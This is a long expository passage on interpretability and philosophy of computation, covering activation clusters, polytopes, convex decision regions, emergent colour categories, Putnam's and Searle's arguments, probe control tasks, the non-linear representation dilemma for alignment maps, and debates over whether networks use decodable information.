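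Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to small networks for faces and colours. The arrangement of colours was consistent across the colour networks and matched human judgments. In the face networks, the arrangement of categories could vary from one network to another and did not always match intuitions about which faces are alike. Colour may therefore be an unusually favourable case, and results about it may not carry over to the photograph of a known person.

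### Polytopes

Besides clusters, many networks have other divisions that exist before anyone labels them. These networks use ReLU units, which replace negative totals with zero. A unit is "on" when its total is positive and "off" otherwise, and the places where it switches form an edge in the space of the layer's inputs. The units' edges together cut this space into flat-sided pieces called polytopes. Within one polytope the same units are on, so the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. In a plane, n straight edges make at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, which is 4 for two units and 56 for ten. With more dimensions and layers, the number becomes extremely large.

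*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), by researchers at the AI company Conjecture, proposed that groups of neighbouring polytopes are the basic units of meaning. Neighbouring polytopes differ in whether a single unit is on, so the network usually transforms points in them in similar ways. The researchers clustered activations from InceptionV1 and the early language model GPT-2 small. Most of the clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering also worked when they used only which units were on.

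They then counted the edges between pairs of images, relative to the distance between them. There were more edges between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small, but clearer in later layers. They also predicted that scaling an image's activations up or down would change their meaning only where it crossed many edges, but this held only in part. When they scaled the activations down, they crossed a dense band of edges, which seems to mark the lowest scale at which the activations keep their meaning. When they scaled them up, however, the network's answer often changed in places with few edges.

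Polytopes have an advantage over clusters because the weights determine them exactly, without an observer having to choose a distance or a threshold. But a network with random weights also has polytopes, and in a trained network they are far smaller than any category people have a word for. To get anything like "war zone", someone has to group them, which again requires a clustering method. Their edges are sharp but make poor category boundaries, because crossing one usually changes very little.

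### Convex regions

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that concepts are regions in a "conceptual space" whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or sweetness, and that natural concepts are convex regions. A region is convex if everything on the straight line between any two members is also a member, so a disc is convex and a crescent is not. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) explains that Gärdenfors supported the convexity claim with experiments on how people divide up colours and with the argument that convex regions are easy to learn. For instance, if people assign each thing to the category whose typical example it most resembles, the resulting regions are convex.

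A concept can have such a shape without having an exact edge. The same paper describes a fuzzy version, in which membership depends on the distance d from a core of clear cases:

membership = e^(−d²/(2σ²))

Here σ sets how quickly membership falls. It is 1 in the core, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.14 at 2σ.

Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, replies that all the arguments for convexity rest on controversial assumptions. Crabbé and van der Schaar's square of animals illustrates how convexity can fail in a network. Tigers and zebras are at opposite corners, and lions and cows are at the other two, so the centre of the square is halfway between the animals in each pair. If "striped" and "plain" were both convex, an animal at the centre would have to be both.

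In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured convexity in networks for images, speech, wrist movements, text and blood cells. For one measure, they took two inputs that a network assigned to the same class and marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations. They ran these points through the rest of the network and counted how many it still assigned to that class. For the other, which allows for curved arrangements, they linked each input to its ten nearest neighbours in activation space, found the shortest route along these links between two members of a class, and measured how much of the route stayed inside the class.

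All the scores were well above those for random labels, and they generally rose when the researchers fine-tuned the networks (trained them further on the class labels). Classes with more convex regions before fine-tuning also tended to be classified more accurately afterwards, but the correlation was weak (0.22 for the neighbour measure and 0.24 for the straight-line measure).

In the last layer, however, straight-line convexity follows from the way the network picks an answer. Each class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so a point halfway between two others gets the average of their scores. If "cat" scores higher than "dog" at both points, it also scores higher halfway between them. This would hold for a network with random weights too. More importantly, the researchers started from human categories. Even for networks that had learned without labels, they defined the regions by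 training an added output layer on labelled examples. Their results therefore suggest that many human categories have a simple shape in activation space, but not that the network would have singled out those categories without the labels.

In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that the convexity of regions in image networks correlates with how well the networks match people's behaviour in similarity tasks.

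### Colour borders without colour labels

A study of colour provides better evidence, because the network's original training included no colour labels. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) used ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to sort pictures of a coloured word by hue. The training examples for each class came from a narrow band of hues. The researchers then tested hues from the whole colour circle and recorded where the network's answer switched from one class to the next.

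Suppose two neighbouring bands are centred on 0 and 60 degrees. If the network's activations change evenly with hue, the answer should switch at about 30 degrees, and moving both bands by 10 degrees should move the switch to 40. If the activations already group certain hues together, the switch should stay where it is. The researchers tried 150 positions of the bands for each number of classes from four to nine, training 900 new output layers in total.

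The borders mostly stayed in place, and seven of them stood out. To measure their stability, the researchers calculated how far they had to shift one set of results to match another. The distribution of these shifts overlapped by 74% with the distribution for a network trained directly on the seven colour categories, and by 48% with that for a simulation in which the borders moved along with the bands. The distribution differed significantly from both, so the network did have colour categories, though not strict ones. Larger networks of the same family had similar borders.

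The researchers also looked for the borders with a search program, which started from random sets of seven borders and repeatedly selected and recombined the sets that made the colours quickest for the network to learn. In twelve runs, the program arrived at nearly the same borders as the first method, except between green and turquoise, where the first method had not found a sharp border either. This is good evidence for the positions of the borders, but not for their number, because the researchers took the number seven from the first experiment.

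To compare the network with people, the researchers asked ten observers, two of whom were co-authors, to match a colour to one of seven coloured discs. Each observer did this 1,225 times with different sets of discs. The borders between the observers' colour categories also tended to stay in place when the discs changed. As in the network, the categories were narrow between red and yellow and broadest in green, and some borders were stronger than others.

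The borders stayed in place when the researchers moved the examples, so the choice of examples cannot explain them. This is strong evidence that a network can have divisions of its own, although they still depend on what people trained it to do. A network of the same design, trained on the same images to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, had some stable colour borders, but not human-like ones. The borders were also gradual in one respect, since in a harder test with several coloured words in each picture, errors were rarest near the middle of a category and became more common towards its edges.

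### Different distances, different clusters

One objection to clusters is that they depend on how an observer measures distance. In the made-up scene network, picture A (a shelled street) is at (0.7, 0.8), picture B (a collapsed block of flats) is at (0.5, 0.5), and a picture of a checkpoint is at (0.4, 0.9). A is closer to the checkpoint picture (0.32) than to B (0.36).

Suppose the hidden units are ReLUs, and an engineer doubles the weights and bias going into the first one and halves the weight coming out of it. Every h1 doubles and the output formula becomes p = σ(3h1 − 3), so each picture keeps the same probability of review. But A is now closer to B, at a distance of 0.50, than to the checkpoint, at 0.61. In a large layer, changes like this could split or merge clusters without changing the network's outputs.

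Shea accepts that the units of distance are arbitrary and replies that only relative closeness within a layer matters, but stretching one axis changes which points are relatively close. It would be better to measure the distance between two activations by how differently they affect later layers. The scene network's output does not depend on h2, so differences in h2 should not count. Measured by output, A (0.77) is closer to B (0.50) than to the checkpoint (0.35), whichever version of the network one uses. Straight-line convexity also avoids the problem, because a convex region stays convex when an axis is stretched.

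The clusters also depend on the clustering method. The NETtalk researchers joined the closest points into pairs, then joined the pairs into larger and larger groups to produce a tree. The tree does not determine where to stop joining. If five inputs give a unit activations of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, joining neighbours up to 1 apart gives three clusters, joining those up to 2 apart gives two, and joining those up to 4 apart gives one. In NETtalk, a coarse grouping gives vowels and consonants, a finer one gives narrower types of sound, and both are useful descriptions of the same activations.

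Clusters therefore depend partly on the observer, but they are not arbitrary. The colour borders are convincing because two quite different procedures put most of them in the same places. To be convincing, a "war zone" cluster would similarly have to reappear when researchers changed the distance measure, the clustering program and the collection of pictures.

### Clusters without a human name

A cluster can be stable without matching any human word, like the colour borders in the network trained on natural and man-made scenes. The two groups in the tank story would have matched "morning light" better than "tank". A cluster that someone labels "war zone" might contain pictures with grey dust and broken concrete, so it would include an earthquake and leave out an occupied town whose buildings are intact. The observer would then have given the wrong name to a grouping that was still the network's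 own.

Shea's rule for content is meant to settle what a cluster stands for, but it needs a limit on which properties count. If all the inputs in a cluster are red, they are also all "red or blue or green or yellow". Shea excludes such descriptions by allowing only properties that could figure in natural laws, and leaves it to other philosophers to explain which properties those are. Smoke and rubble plausibly qualify, but "war zone" is more doubtful, because whether a damaged street counts as one depends on who damaged it and why.

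### Categories without a cluster

Other categories may not form a cluster. "Political dispute" covers Kashmir, the Kuril Islands, abortion law and fishing quotas. A language model's activations might group texts on these topics with other texts about India, islands, medicine and fish. Even if each topic had a convex region, those regions combined might not be convex.

The wrist-movement data in Tětková and colleagues' study are a similar case. Annotators had sorted the recordings into 213 activities, which other researchers later merged into four classes by energy use. Even in the last layer, where straight-line convexity is guaranteed, the neighbour measure stayed below 100%. Tětková and colleagues suggest that the classes may consist of several separate pieces. That would not be surprising, since activities that use similar amounts of energy can have little else in common.

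Their text experiment used RoBERTa, a language model, and about 18,000 posts from twenty online discussion groups, some of them political. With the model's own weights unchanged, an added output layer assigned 60% of the posts to the right group, compared with about 5% for guessing. Fine-tuning raised this to 68.9% and made the regions more convex. Topics of this kind can therefore be decoded from the model's activations, but the clearer separation came partly from training on the labels, and each group is much narrower than "political dispute".

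A labelled region can exist without any cluster. Suppose the scene network receives a series of pictures whose activations are spread evenly along the line from the beach at (0.2, 0.1) to the shelled street at (0.7, 0.8). The war-zone probe still divides the series where its score reaches zero, although the activations have no gap there. A probe for "political dispute" might also divide texts where there is no gap. It could still be accurate and useful, but its maker's choice of examples and threshold would determine where it divides them.

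## Whether any category can be read into any activations

If a probe's maker can choose where its boundary goes, they might be able to read any category into any activations. Some philosophers have argued that an observer can find any computation in any object, even a rock, given enough freedom in interpreting it. Neural network researchers have since proved something similar about one of their own methods.

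### A rock that classifies photographs

Philosophers have asked what connects a computation, which is a series of abstract steps, to the physical computer that performs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes an early, simple answer by Hilary Putnam. His answer requires only that the object's physical states can be mapped to the computation's steps so that, whenever the computation goes from one step to the next, the object goes from a state mapped to the first step to a state mapped to the second.

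In 1988 Putnam argued that this makes computation far too common. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An object carries out a computation if some mapping matches its successive physical states to the computation's successive steps.
2. Any mapping will do, even one that groups very different physical states together.
3. Ordinary objects pass through so many states that such a mapping exists for any computation without inputs and outputs.
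4. Every ordinary object therefore carries out every such computation.

The encyclopedia illustrates the method with a rock that warms in the morning sun and passes through four temperatures. If the first and third temperatures count as 0 and the others as 1, the rock carries out the computation of a circuit that alternates between 0 and 1. The last two columns of the table do the same for two made-up programs that sort photographs.

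| Rock's temperature | Flipping circuit | "War zone" program | "Beach" program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0 | start | start |
| 21° | 1 | smoke found | sand found |
| 22° | 0 | rubble found | sea found |
| 23° | 1 | answer: war zone | answer: beach |

The rock has classified a photograph as a war zone under one mapping and as a beach under another. Its temperatures are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the person who wrote the mapping.

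Putnam reached a weaker conclusion about systems with inputs and outputs, such as neural networks. The system's physical inputs and outputs must match those of the computation. But infinitely many computations turn the same input into the same output, and on Putnam's account the system carries out all of them. In the made-up scene network, the matching requirement would fix the picture that goes in and the probability of review that comes out, but not what happens in between, so one observer could say that the network found soldiers and another that it found smoke.

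### Searle's claim about symbols

In 1992 John Searle made a related claim that does not depend on how many mappings there are. He argued that syntax, the division of a process into symbols and rules, is not part of physics. A chip has voltages just as a rock has temperatures, but in his view a voltage is a "1" only because someone treats it as one. If philosophers found limits so strict that each chip had exactly one permitted mapping, Putnam's argument would fail, but Searle could still reply that people had assigned the "1".

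Searle is better known for the Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980 in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. His answers are good, but he understands none of them. Searle accepts that the man is manipulating symbols and denies only that this amounts to understanding. The Chinese Room therefore challenges the claim that a network judges its input, but not the claim that it computes something independently of an observer, which Searle disputed in his 1992 argument.

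### Limits on the mapping

If Putnam were right, saying that a network computes something would not distinguish it from a rock. Many philosophers therefore reject the premise that any mapping from physical states to computational states is enough for a system to compute.

David Chalmers and Jack Copeland require the mapping to hold for states that could have occurred but didn't, as well as for those that did. A flipping circuit goes from 0 to 1 whenever it is at 0. A rock at 20° goes to 21° in the morning but may go to 19° in the evening, so it does not meet this requirement. The scene network meets it because its formula determines an output for every picture it might have received. Chalmers also requires separate parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the object.

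Copeland also objects that a genuine description requires fixing the mapping first and then using it to work out what the object will do. Whoever wrote the table above already knew which answer each program had to reach and fitted the temperatures to that answer.

Peter Godfrey-Smith requires physical states assigned to the same computational step to resemble each other. This rules out a group that includes 20° and 22° but excludes 21°. A compact region of activation space would meet this requirement. The activations for striped animals in Crabbé and van der Schaar's example might not, because they lie in opposite corners of the space.

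Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed a stricter test in 2024. An observer must be able to learn exactly as much about the rest of the computation from each physical state as from the step it is assigned to. The rock fails this test too, because an observer who knows that the rock is at 21° can tell whether this is the first or second "1", which can't be learned from knowing only that the circuit is at "1".

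The war-zone region of the scene network would also fail. The shelled street and the checkpoint both lie in it, but their probabilities of review are 0.77 and 0.35, so the exact activations predict what the network will do next better than the label "war zone" does. By this standard, "war zone" is not a step in the network's computation, though the network may well compute something.

### Computation relative to a context

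These limits may still permit several mappings. For example, one can describe a brain at many levels of detail, and each level gives a different computation. But a description can depend on context without being arbitrary.

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, give the example of a transistor, a tiny electronic switch. Engineers decide which voltages count as "high", and could have decided differently. Once they have decided, the device determines whether such a voltage opens a gate or drives another transistor, and an engineer who gets this wrong will build a circuit that does not work.

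Philosophers called externalists include the system's surroundings in the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view with two physically identical systems, one surrounded by water and the other by a different liquid that looks the same. Externalists hold that the two systems are in different computational states because their symbols stand for different things, while internalists hold that the states are the same.

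Suppose one copy of the scene network receives pictures from a country at war and another receives pictures from an earthquake zone. Both copies produce the activations (0.5, 0.5) for a picture of a collapsed block of flats. An externalist could say that these activations are about shelling in one copy and earthquakes in the other. What the activations are about would then depend on where the pictures come from, which is a matter of fact.

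### Probes that learn random labels

Researchers who train probes face a practical version of Putnam's problem. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of the scene network's first three pictures, and the shelled street at (0.7, 0.8) and the beach at (0.2, 0.1) come up heads, while the collapsed block at (0.5, 0.5) comes up tails. This linear probe reproduces the result:

q = 100h2 − 140h1 + 19

It gives the street and the beach a score of 1 and the collapsed block a score of −1. A straight line could have matched any other result of the coin tosses too, because it can separate three points in any way unless they all lie on one line. In a layer with 4,000 units, a flat boundary can split 4,001 pictures into any two groups, unless their activations happen to line up in a similar way. A perfect score on the training pictures is therefore no evidence that the activations contain the category.

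Testing a probe on new pictures usually exposes memorisation. The coin-toss probe is so fragile that lowering the street's second activation from 0.80 to 0.78 changes its score from 1 to −1. But a test can fail to expose memorisation if the new pictures are too similar to the old ones.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and used the same label wherever the word occurred. Since the labels meant nothing, a probe could predict them in new sentences only by memorising which label went with which word. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the probe's accuracy on this task from its accuracy on a real one, such as identifying parts of speech, and called the difference selectivity.

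Suppose a large probe is right 95% of the time on parts of speech and 90% on random labels. Its selectivity is only 5 points, so memorization could explain most of its success. A simpler probe that scores 94% and 60% has a selectivity of 34 points and is much better evidence about the activations.

Photographs of known people are especially open to this problem. Suppose an observer randomly divides 500 celebrities into a red team and a blue team, then trains a large probe to predict the team from the network's activations on their photographs. If the activations distinguish the celebrities, the probe may assign new photographs of the same people to the right teams. "Red team" would then be decodable, although the network only distinguished the people and the probe learned which team each belonged to. The observer could detect this by testing the probe on celebrities left out of the training,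 because it could only guess their teams.

Control tasks did not settle how complex a probe may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) list several other proposals, such as weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and conclude that researchers never resolved the issue. They then show that the same problem arises in a method meant to avoid it.

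### What an alignment map does

That method tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm by changing its activations and observing the output. In one task that Sutter and colleagues used, the network completes sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. If the giver was named first, the algorithm answers with the second name. Otherwise it answers with the first.

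Researchers use an alignment map to look for this variable in a network. The map is a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers, some of which stand for the variable. Researchers usually train the map, much as they would a probe.

The test needs a second sentence in which the first-named person is the giver. A program copies the numbers for the variable from the second sentence's list into the first sentence's list. It then uses the map in reverse to turn the first sentence's list back into activations, and the rest of the network runs as usual. According to the algorithm, the answer to the first sentence should now change from "Juana" to "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

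### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove that this test is trivial if any alignment map is allowed. They make five assumptions:

- One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as is the case for texts and digital pictures.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
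- The network gives the right answer to every input.

If these assumptions hold, then for every algorithm that solves the task, there is an alignment map under which the network matches the algorithm perfectly. The match holds under all interventions that use values from runs on actual inputs.

A two-unit layer and three possible pictures are enough to show the idea of the proof. The map can rewrite the activations for the pictures as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), so either number alone identifies the picture. If the first number stands for the algorithm's variable, one can look up the variable's value for each picture.

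If an experimenter copies the first number of picture 2 into the list for picture 1, the result is (2, 1), which no picture produces. The map can therefore turn (2, 1) back into any activations not yet in use, and the proof chooses some that lead to the answer the algorithm would give. Such activations are always available because there are more real numbers than inputs. The full proof repeats this layer by layer.

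So the algorithm's answers are built into the map, much as the desired answers were built into the table for the rock. This also shows that Chalmers's requirement about states that did not occur is not enough without his other limits. The experiment tests such states, but they are selected through the map to fit the algorithm. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts would exclude many of these maps, because they can mix all the units in a layer.

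### Matching untrained models

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks, using language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million weights, had learned the task with the names.

With complex non-linear maps, all the models matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy before training, when their weights were still random. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they cannot solve the task. After full training, the smaller models matched the algorithm less well than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training may have made the necessary information harder for the map to extract.

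They also followed the largest model through its training. It began to solve the task at around step 3,000, but a map with eight layers matched it almost perfectly at every stage, including before then. The random model preserved enough information about the sentence for the map, which is itself a neural network, to learn the rest of the task.

Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that had not occurred in training, so the map had not found a general variable for the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, which means fitting the given examples without learning anything that applies to others.

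Some matches failed even on familiar data. In another experiment, a small network received four lists of numbers. It had to compare the first two for equality, do the same for the last two, and output only whether the two results agreed. Untrained versions of this network reached over 80% for an algorithm that computed both equalities separately. But all the maps stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that copied the first list before computing the answer. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for this algorithm.

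### What linear maps buy

Allowing only linear maps can block most of these matches. The maps in these experiments could rotate or mirror activation space but not bend it, so they preserved all distances and could not send each unwanted combination to a convenient place. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly along with the model's own.

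That makes linear maps more informative, but only if the network stores the relevant information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. In the network for equalities, linear maps matched well in the early layers and much worse in the third, while non-linear maps matched well in all of them. We cannot tell from the accuracy alone whether the third layer stores the information non-linearly or the non-linear map computed it.

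Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Loose limits on the map allow categories that are not there, but tightening them may hide categories that are. The researchers lean towards linear maps for the names task but admit that they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that they, like non-linear maps, can learn part of a task.

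Testing a probe on new material is a better safeguard than only requiring it to be linear. Such a test would have exposed the coin-toss probe, which was linear, and it did expose the maps that had only learned particular names. For a "war zone" probe, the new material would be pictures from other wars and other photographers. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network also helps, because it shows how much one can read from activations that training has not shaped.

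### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner (2026) revives the philosophical argument in a stronger form. He argues that physical processes become computation only when an experiencing being, which he calls the mapmaker, divides them into symbols. Lerchner is a researcher at Google DeepMind, but his paper states that it does not reflect his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

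Lerchner argues that a person forms the concept "red" by experiencing many red things and filtering out what varies between them. The person can then use a physical token, such as a voltage, as a symbol for that concept. Nothing in the voltage connects it to red, so the connection exists only in the person's mind. Since a computation consists of such symbols, Lerchner concludes that it presupposes a conscious being.

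His argument depends heavily on a distinction between discretising and "alphabetising". A transistor discretises when it settles at a stable level such as 5 volts, which is a purely physical event. Alphabetising means assigning such levels to a finite set of symbols chosen beforehand, such as 0 and 1, and only a mapmaker can do that. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it does not change the computation if the mapmaker assigns both voltages to the same symbol.

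Lerchner also gives an example much like Putnam's. A device steps through a fixed series of voltages, which one observer can read as a melody, another as the same melody backwards, and a third as stock market prices. He argues that nothing in the voltages makes any one reading correct.

Lerchner applies this to neural networks. A computer stores each activation as a number from a finite set, even though activations may look continuous. An analogue chip would not change his conclusion, because calling a pattern of charge a "hidden state" already makes it a symbol. He also denies that clusters are concepts. Without an experience of red behind it, he writes, a cluster of red things is "just a high-density region in a vector space".

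From this he concludes that no program can produce consciousness, however large or complex, because computation already depends on a conscious mapmaker. He compares such a program to a simulation of photosynthesis, which produces no sugar. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of its physical make-up, not its program.

### Replies to Lerchner

Ma and Kanai accept that labels depend on the observer, but they deny that everything about a computation does. How a system responds when someone changes one of its states does not depend on what anyone calls that state.

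They support this by asking what could turn out to be wrong. Renaming the scene network's war-zone region "holiday" changes no prediction about the network. But an observer can test the claim that the probability of review depends on h2 by changing h2. Although the observer chooses what to measure and what to change, the result could prove the claim false.

This also answers the point about 2.0 and 2.1 volts. If the next transistor responds to both voltages in the same way, the circuit itself treats them alike. Ma and Kanai use an idea from Piccinini to make this point. Which digit people call "0" and which "1" is arbitrary, but the way a machine processes its physical states determines which states belong to the same digit.

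Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Lerchner against replies of this kind by arguing that someone still has to choose the system's boundaries and decide which physical states count as the same. Better experiments limit these choices, but in their view the result is still a map, however well drawn. Ma and Kanai concede that their account works only once a scientist has made such choices, and that different theories may favour different levels of detail.

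Both sides therefore agree that descriptions of a computation involve choices. They disagree about whether what remains apart from those choices could be enough for consciousness. Ma and Kanai leave open whether any digital system is conscious and whether consciousness depends on chemistry. Their reply succeeds against the more general claim that computation is nothing but labelling, because a physical process can occur without an observer to describe it, as a heart moves blood whether or not anyone describes it as a pump.

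Bishop and Nasuto also think that a state means something to a system only if the system maintains itself and has something at stake, as living things do and computers do not. As evidence, they mention that a robot Nasuto and colleagues controlled with rat neurons grown in a dish showed no sign of understanding. But the cultured neurons lacked both most of a brain's structure and a body to maintain, so the experiment cannot show which absence was responsible.

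### Recognising a war zone

Suppose a probe places a network's activations for the shelled street in the region labelled "war zone", and a researcher concludes that the network recognised the street as a war zone. Putnam's argument and the theorem about alignment maps may undermine this conclusion, depending on how the researcher found the region. If they tried ever more complex probes until one gave the answer they wanted, we learn as little about the network from their conclusion as we learn about the rock from the table.

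These arguments are much weaker if the researcher chose a simple probe in advance, and it worked on pictures from unfamiliar wars, did much better than it did on random labels, and failed on an untrained network. A person would still have named the region and chosen its threshold, but the probe could get these results only if training had produced a systematic difference in the activations. The results would not show whether later layers respond to that difference.

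Searle and Lerchner argue that people assign all symbols. If they are right, this is as true of a network that separates war zones from beaches perfectly as of one that cannot separate them at all, so their arguments cannot count against a claim that distinguishes the two networks. Lerchner also accepts that sensors can connect a machine's symbols to things in the world, and that voltages cause the machine's behaviour. Both points are compatible with a network that reliably responds to war zones.

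If sound, the Chinese Room and Lerchner's argument show that the network did not judge the picture to show a war zone as a person would, because no ordinary computer program could, however accurate. But each argument needs a further premise, either that following a program can never amount to understanding or that concepts require experience. Putnam's argument and the experiments on untrained models support neither premise, because they concern only what an observer can read into a system.

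## Whether the rest of the network uses the region

Even if training has made a network's activations differ systematically between war zones and other scenes, later layers may not use that difference. Some philosophers and neuroscientists therefore look at what an internal state does as well as what causes it. If we apply this approach to networks, a network classifies its input when its later layers use the region as a category, whatever an observer calls it. An observer can't make them do so by choosing a name or moving a threshold.

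### Moving the shelled street

The scene network is small enough to test by hand. Picture A, the shelled street, produces the activations (0.7, 0.8), and the network's output is p = σ(6h1 − 3). The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes one activation and runs the rest of the network as usual.

| Activations (h1, h2) | War-zone score s | Rubble score r | Probability of review p |
|---|---|---|---|
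| (0.7, 0.8), unchanged | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| (0.7, 0) | −0.2 | 2.0 | 0.77 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.35 |

Setting h2 to zero takes the street out of the war-zone region, but the output stays at 0.77 because h2 does not appear in the output formula. Lowering h1 to 0.4 leaves the street in the region but cuts the probability of review by more than half.

The network uses h1, and the war-zone score depends heavily on h1, so the score rises and falls with the probability of review across pictures A, B and C. Someone who had seen only those three pictures might well conclude that the network flags pictures because their activations lie in the war-zone region.

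A network can also use an activation without treating a region as a category. To treat it as one, the network would have to respond similarly throughout the region and differently outside it. Here the output is 0.77 at one point in the war-zone region, 0.35 at another, and 0.77 at a point outside. The agency's rule, which sends a picture to a reviewer if p is at least one half, does create a region that is treated as a category, because it treats all pictures with h1 ≥ 0.5 alike. Neither observer drew that region, and the only obvious name for it is "pictures that go to a reviewer".

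### Information, usability and use

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean when they say an internal state represents something. They distinguish three levels: the state may carry information, be usable, or be used.

A state carries information about something if the two are statistically related and the relation is not a coincidence. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and any hidden layer represents the network's input. The scene network's activations represent war zones, rubble, smoke and anything else that correlates with them. At this level, we can claim only that the activations would help somebody guess whether a picture shows a war zone.

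Usable information must bear on the system's goals, be in a form that later parts could read, or both. The retina's signals contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple decoder can extract it. This processing can make the information easier to read, but it can't add to what the retina supplied about the object. Researchers usually test whether information is in a readable form with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, assuming that the next stage can do the same.

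That assumption may be wrong in either direction. A single neuron in the brain can do more than add, but it is connected to only a few others, so a probe that reads every unit may have more inputs than any neuron does. The assumption is exactly right for the scene network, whose output is a weighted sum put through σ, so the network's last step could have computed the war-zone score. A successful probe therefore supports a claim about how the network could tell war zones from other scenes, though the network may not do it that way.

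A state is used if it affects later processing or behaviour. Baker and colleagues give the example of the fusiform face area, a part of the human brain whose activity carries information about faces. Electrical stimulation there makes people see face-like images, and damage there impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities. Such evidence justifies the claim that differences in the area's activity change what the person sees or does.

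Baker and colleagues do not rank the three levels. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase without knowing its meaning has stored information that does not yet affect how they respond to the language but may matter a great deal once they learn it. A researcher interested only in use would miss this information. At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they think at and which one they publish at. Nobody placed their publications at a higher level than their thinking, though some placed them lower. The poll was informal, but it suggests that some researchers who believe a state is used publish only evidence that it is usable.

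### Evidence that networks leave information unused

The scene network is invented, but researchers have found similar gaps in real systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites several. Ravichander and colleagues found in 2021 that language models can encode linguistic properties their training task does not require. Also in 2021, Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property need not match how much the model's behaviour depends on it.

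Researchers usually test how much a property matters by removing it. Suppose a third observer of the scene network finds that h2 is high when a picture contains soldiers, and builds an accurate "soldiers" probe from h2 alone. An experimenter then sets h2 to zero for every picture. The probe can no longer tell the pictures apart, but each picture's probability of review does not change.

According to Hu and colleagues, Grootswagers and colleagues showed a similar pattern in people in 2018. The category of a seen object can be decoded from many parts of the visual system, but only some of these representations predict how people categorise the object. Prediction is weaker evidence of use than intervention, since activity can predict a choice without contributing to it. Still, the result shows that decodability alone is not enough to infer use.

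Gauthier and Ivanova (2018), in *Does the brain represent words?*, showed that a successful decoder reveals little about what a system is doing. They used brain scans of people reading 384 sentences to train decoders that predicted the list of numbers a language-processing network produced for the same sentence. They did this for seven networks built for different purposes, including translating into French, finding the picture that matches a caption, and judging whether a text is positive or negative.

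Six of the seven decoders beat chance, the exception being the one for positive and negative texts. The best ones ranked the right sentence about 100th out of 384 on average, compared with about 192nd for guessing. These results don't show that the readers were translating into French and searching for pictures as they read. The networks' lists partly predict one another, so the decoders were probably detecting something the networks had in common. Gauthier and Ivanova argue that calling brain activity a representation of meaning is not very informative until one specifies which mechanisms use it and for what task.

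### A robot's progress through its task

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, tested the steps separately in π0.5, a robot-control model that produces movements from camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction. They looked for task progress, which they defined as the share of time remaining, from 1 at the start of a task to 0 at the end.

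They distinguish three properties that such a quantity may have:

- It is weakly decodable if a linear probe can predict it on examples like those used to train the probe.
- It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right value after someone changes the part of the input on which the value depends.
- It is steerable if writing a different value into the activations makes the model act as though that value were correct.

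A probe on the first layer of the model's language part predicted progress with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Larger probes did much worse when trained on shuffled labels than on the real labels, so memorisation does not explain the result.

The researchers then changed instructions such as "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate", without changing the pictures. A robot handling the pear has made no progress with the apple, but the probe's readings were nearly identical, which suggests that the probe relied on the pictures alone.

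A second probe, on the eleventh layer, did better. Its training examples included swapped instructions, all labelled as no progress. It gave readings near 1 for swapped instructions and tracked progress normally for the original ones, but its R² on ordinary examples fell to 0.33. Bhardwaj and colleagues count this as strong decodability. The evidence is weaker than that by their own definition, which rules out retraining, because this probe was trained on the same kind of change it was tested on.

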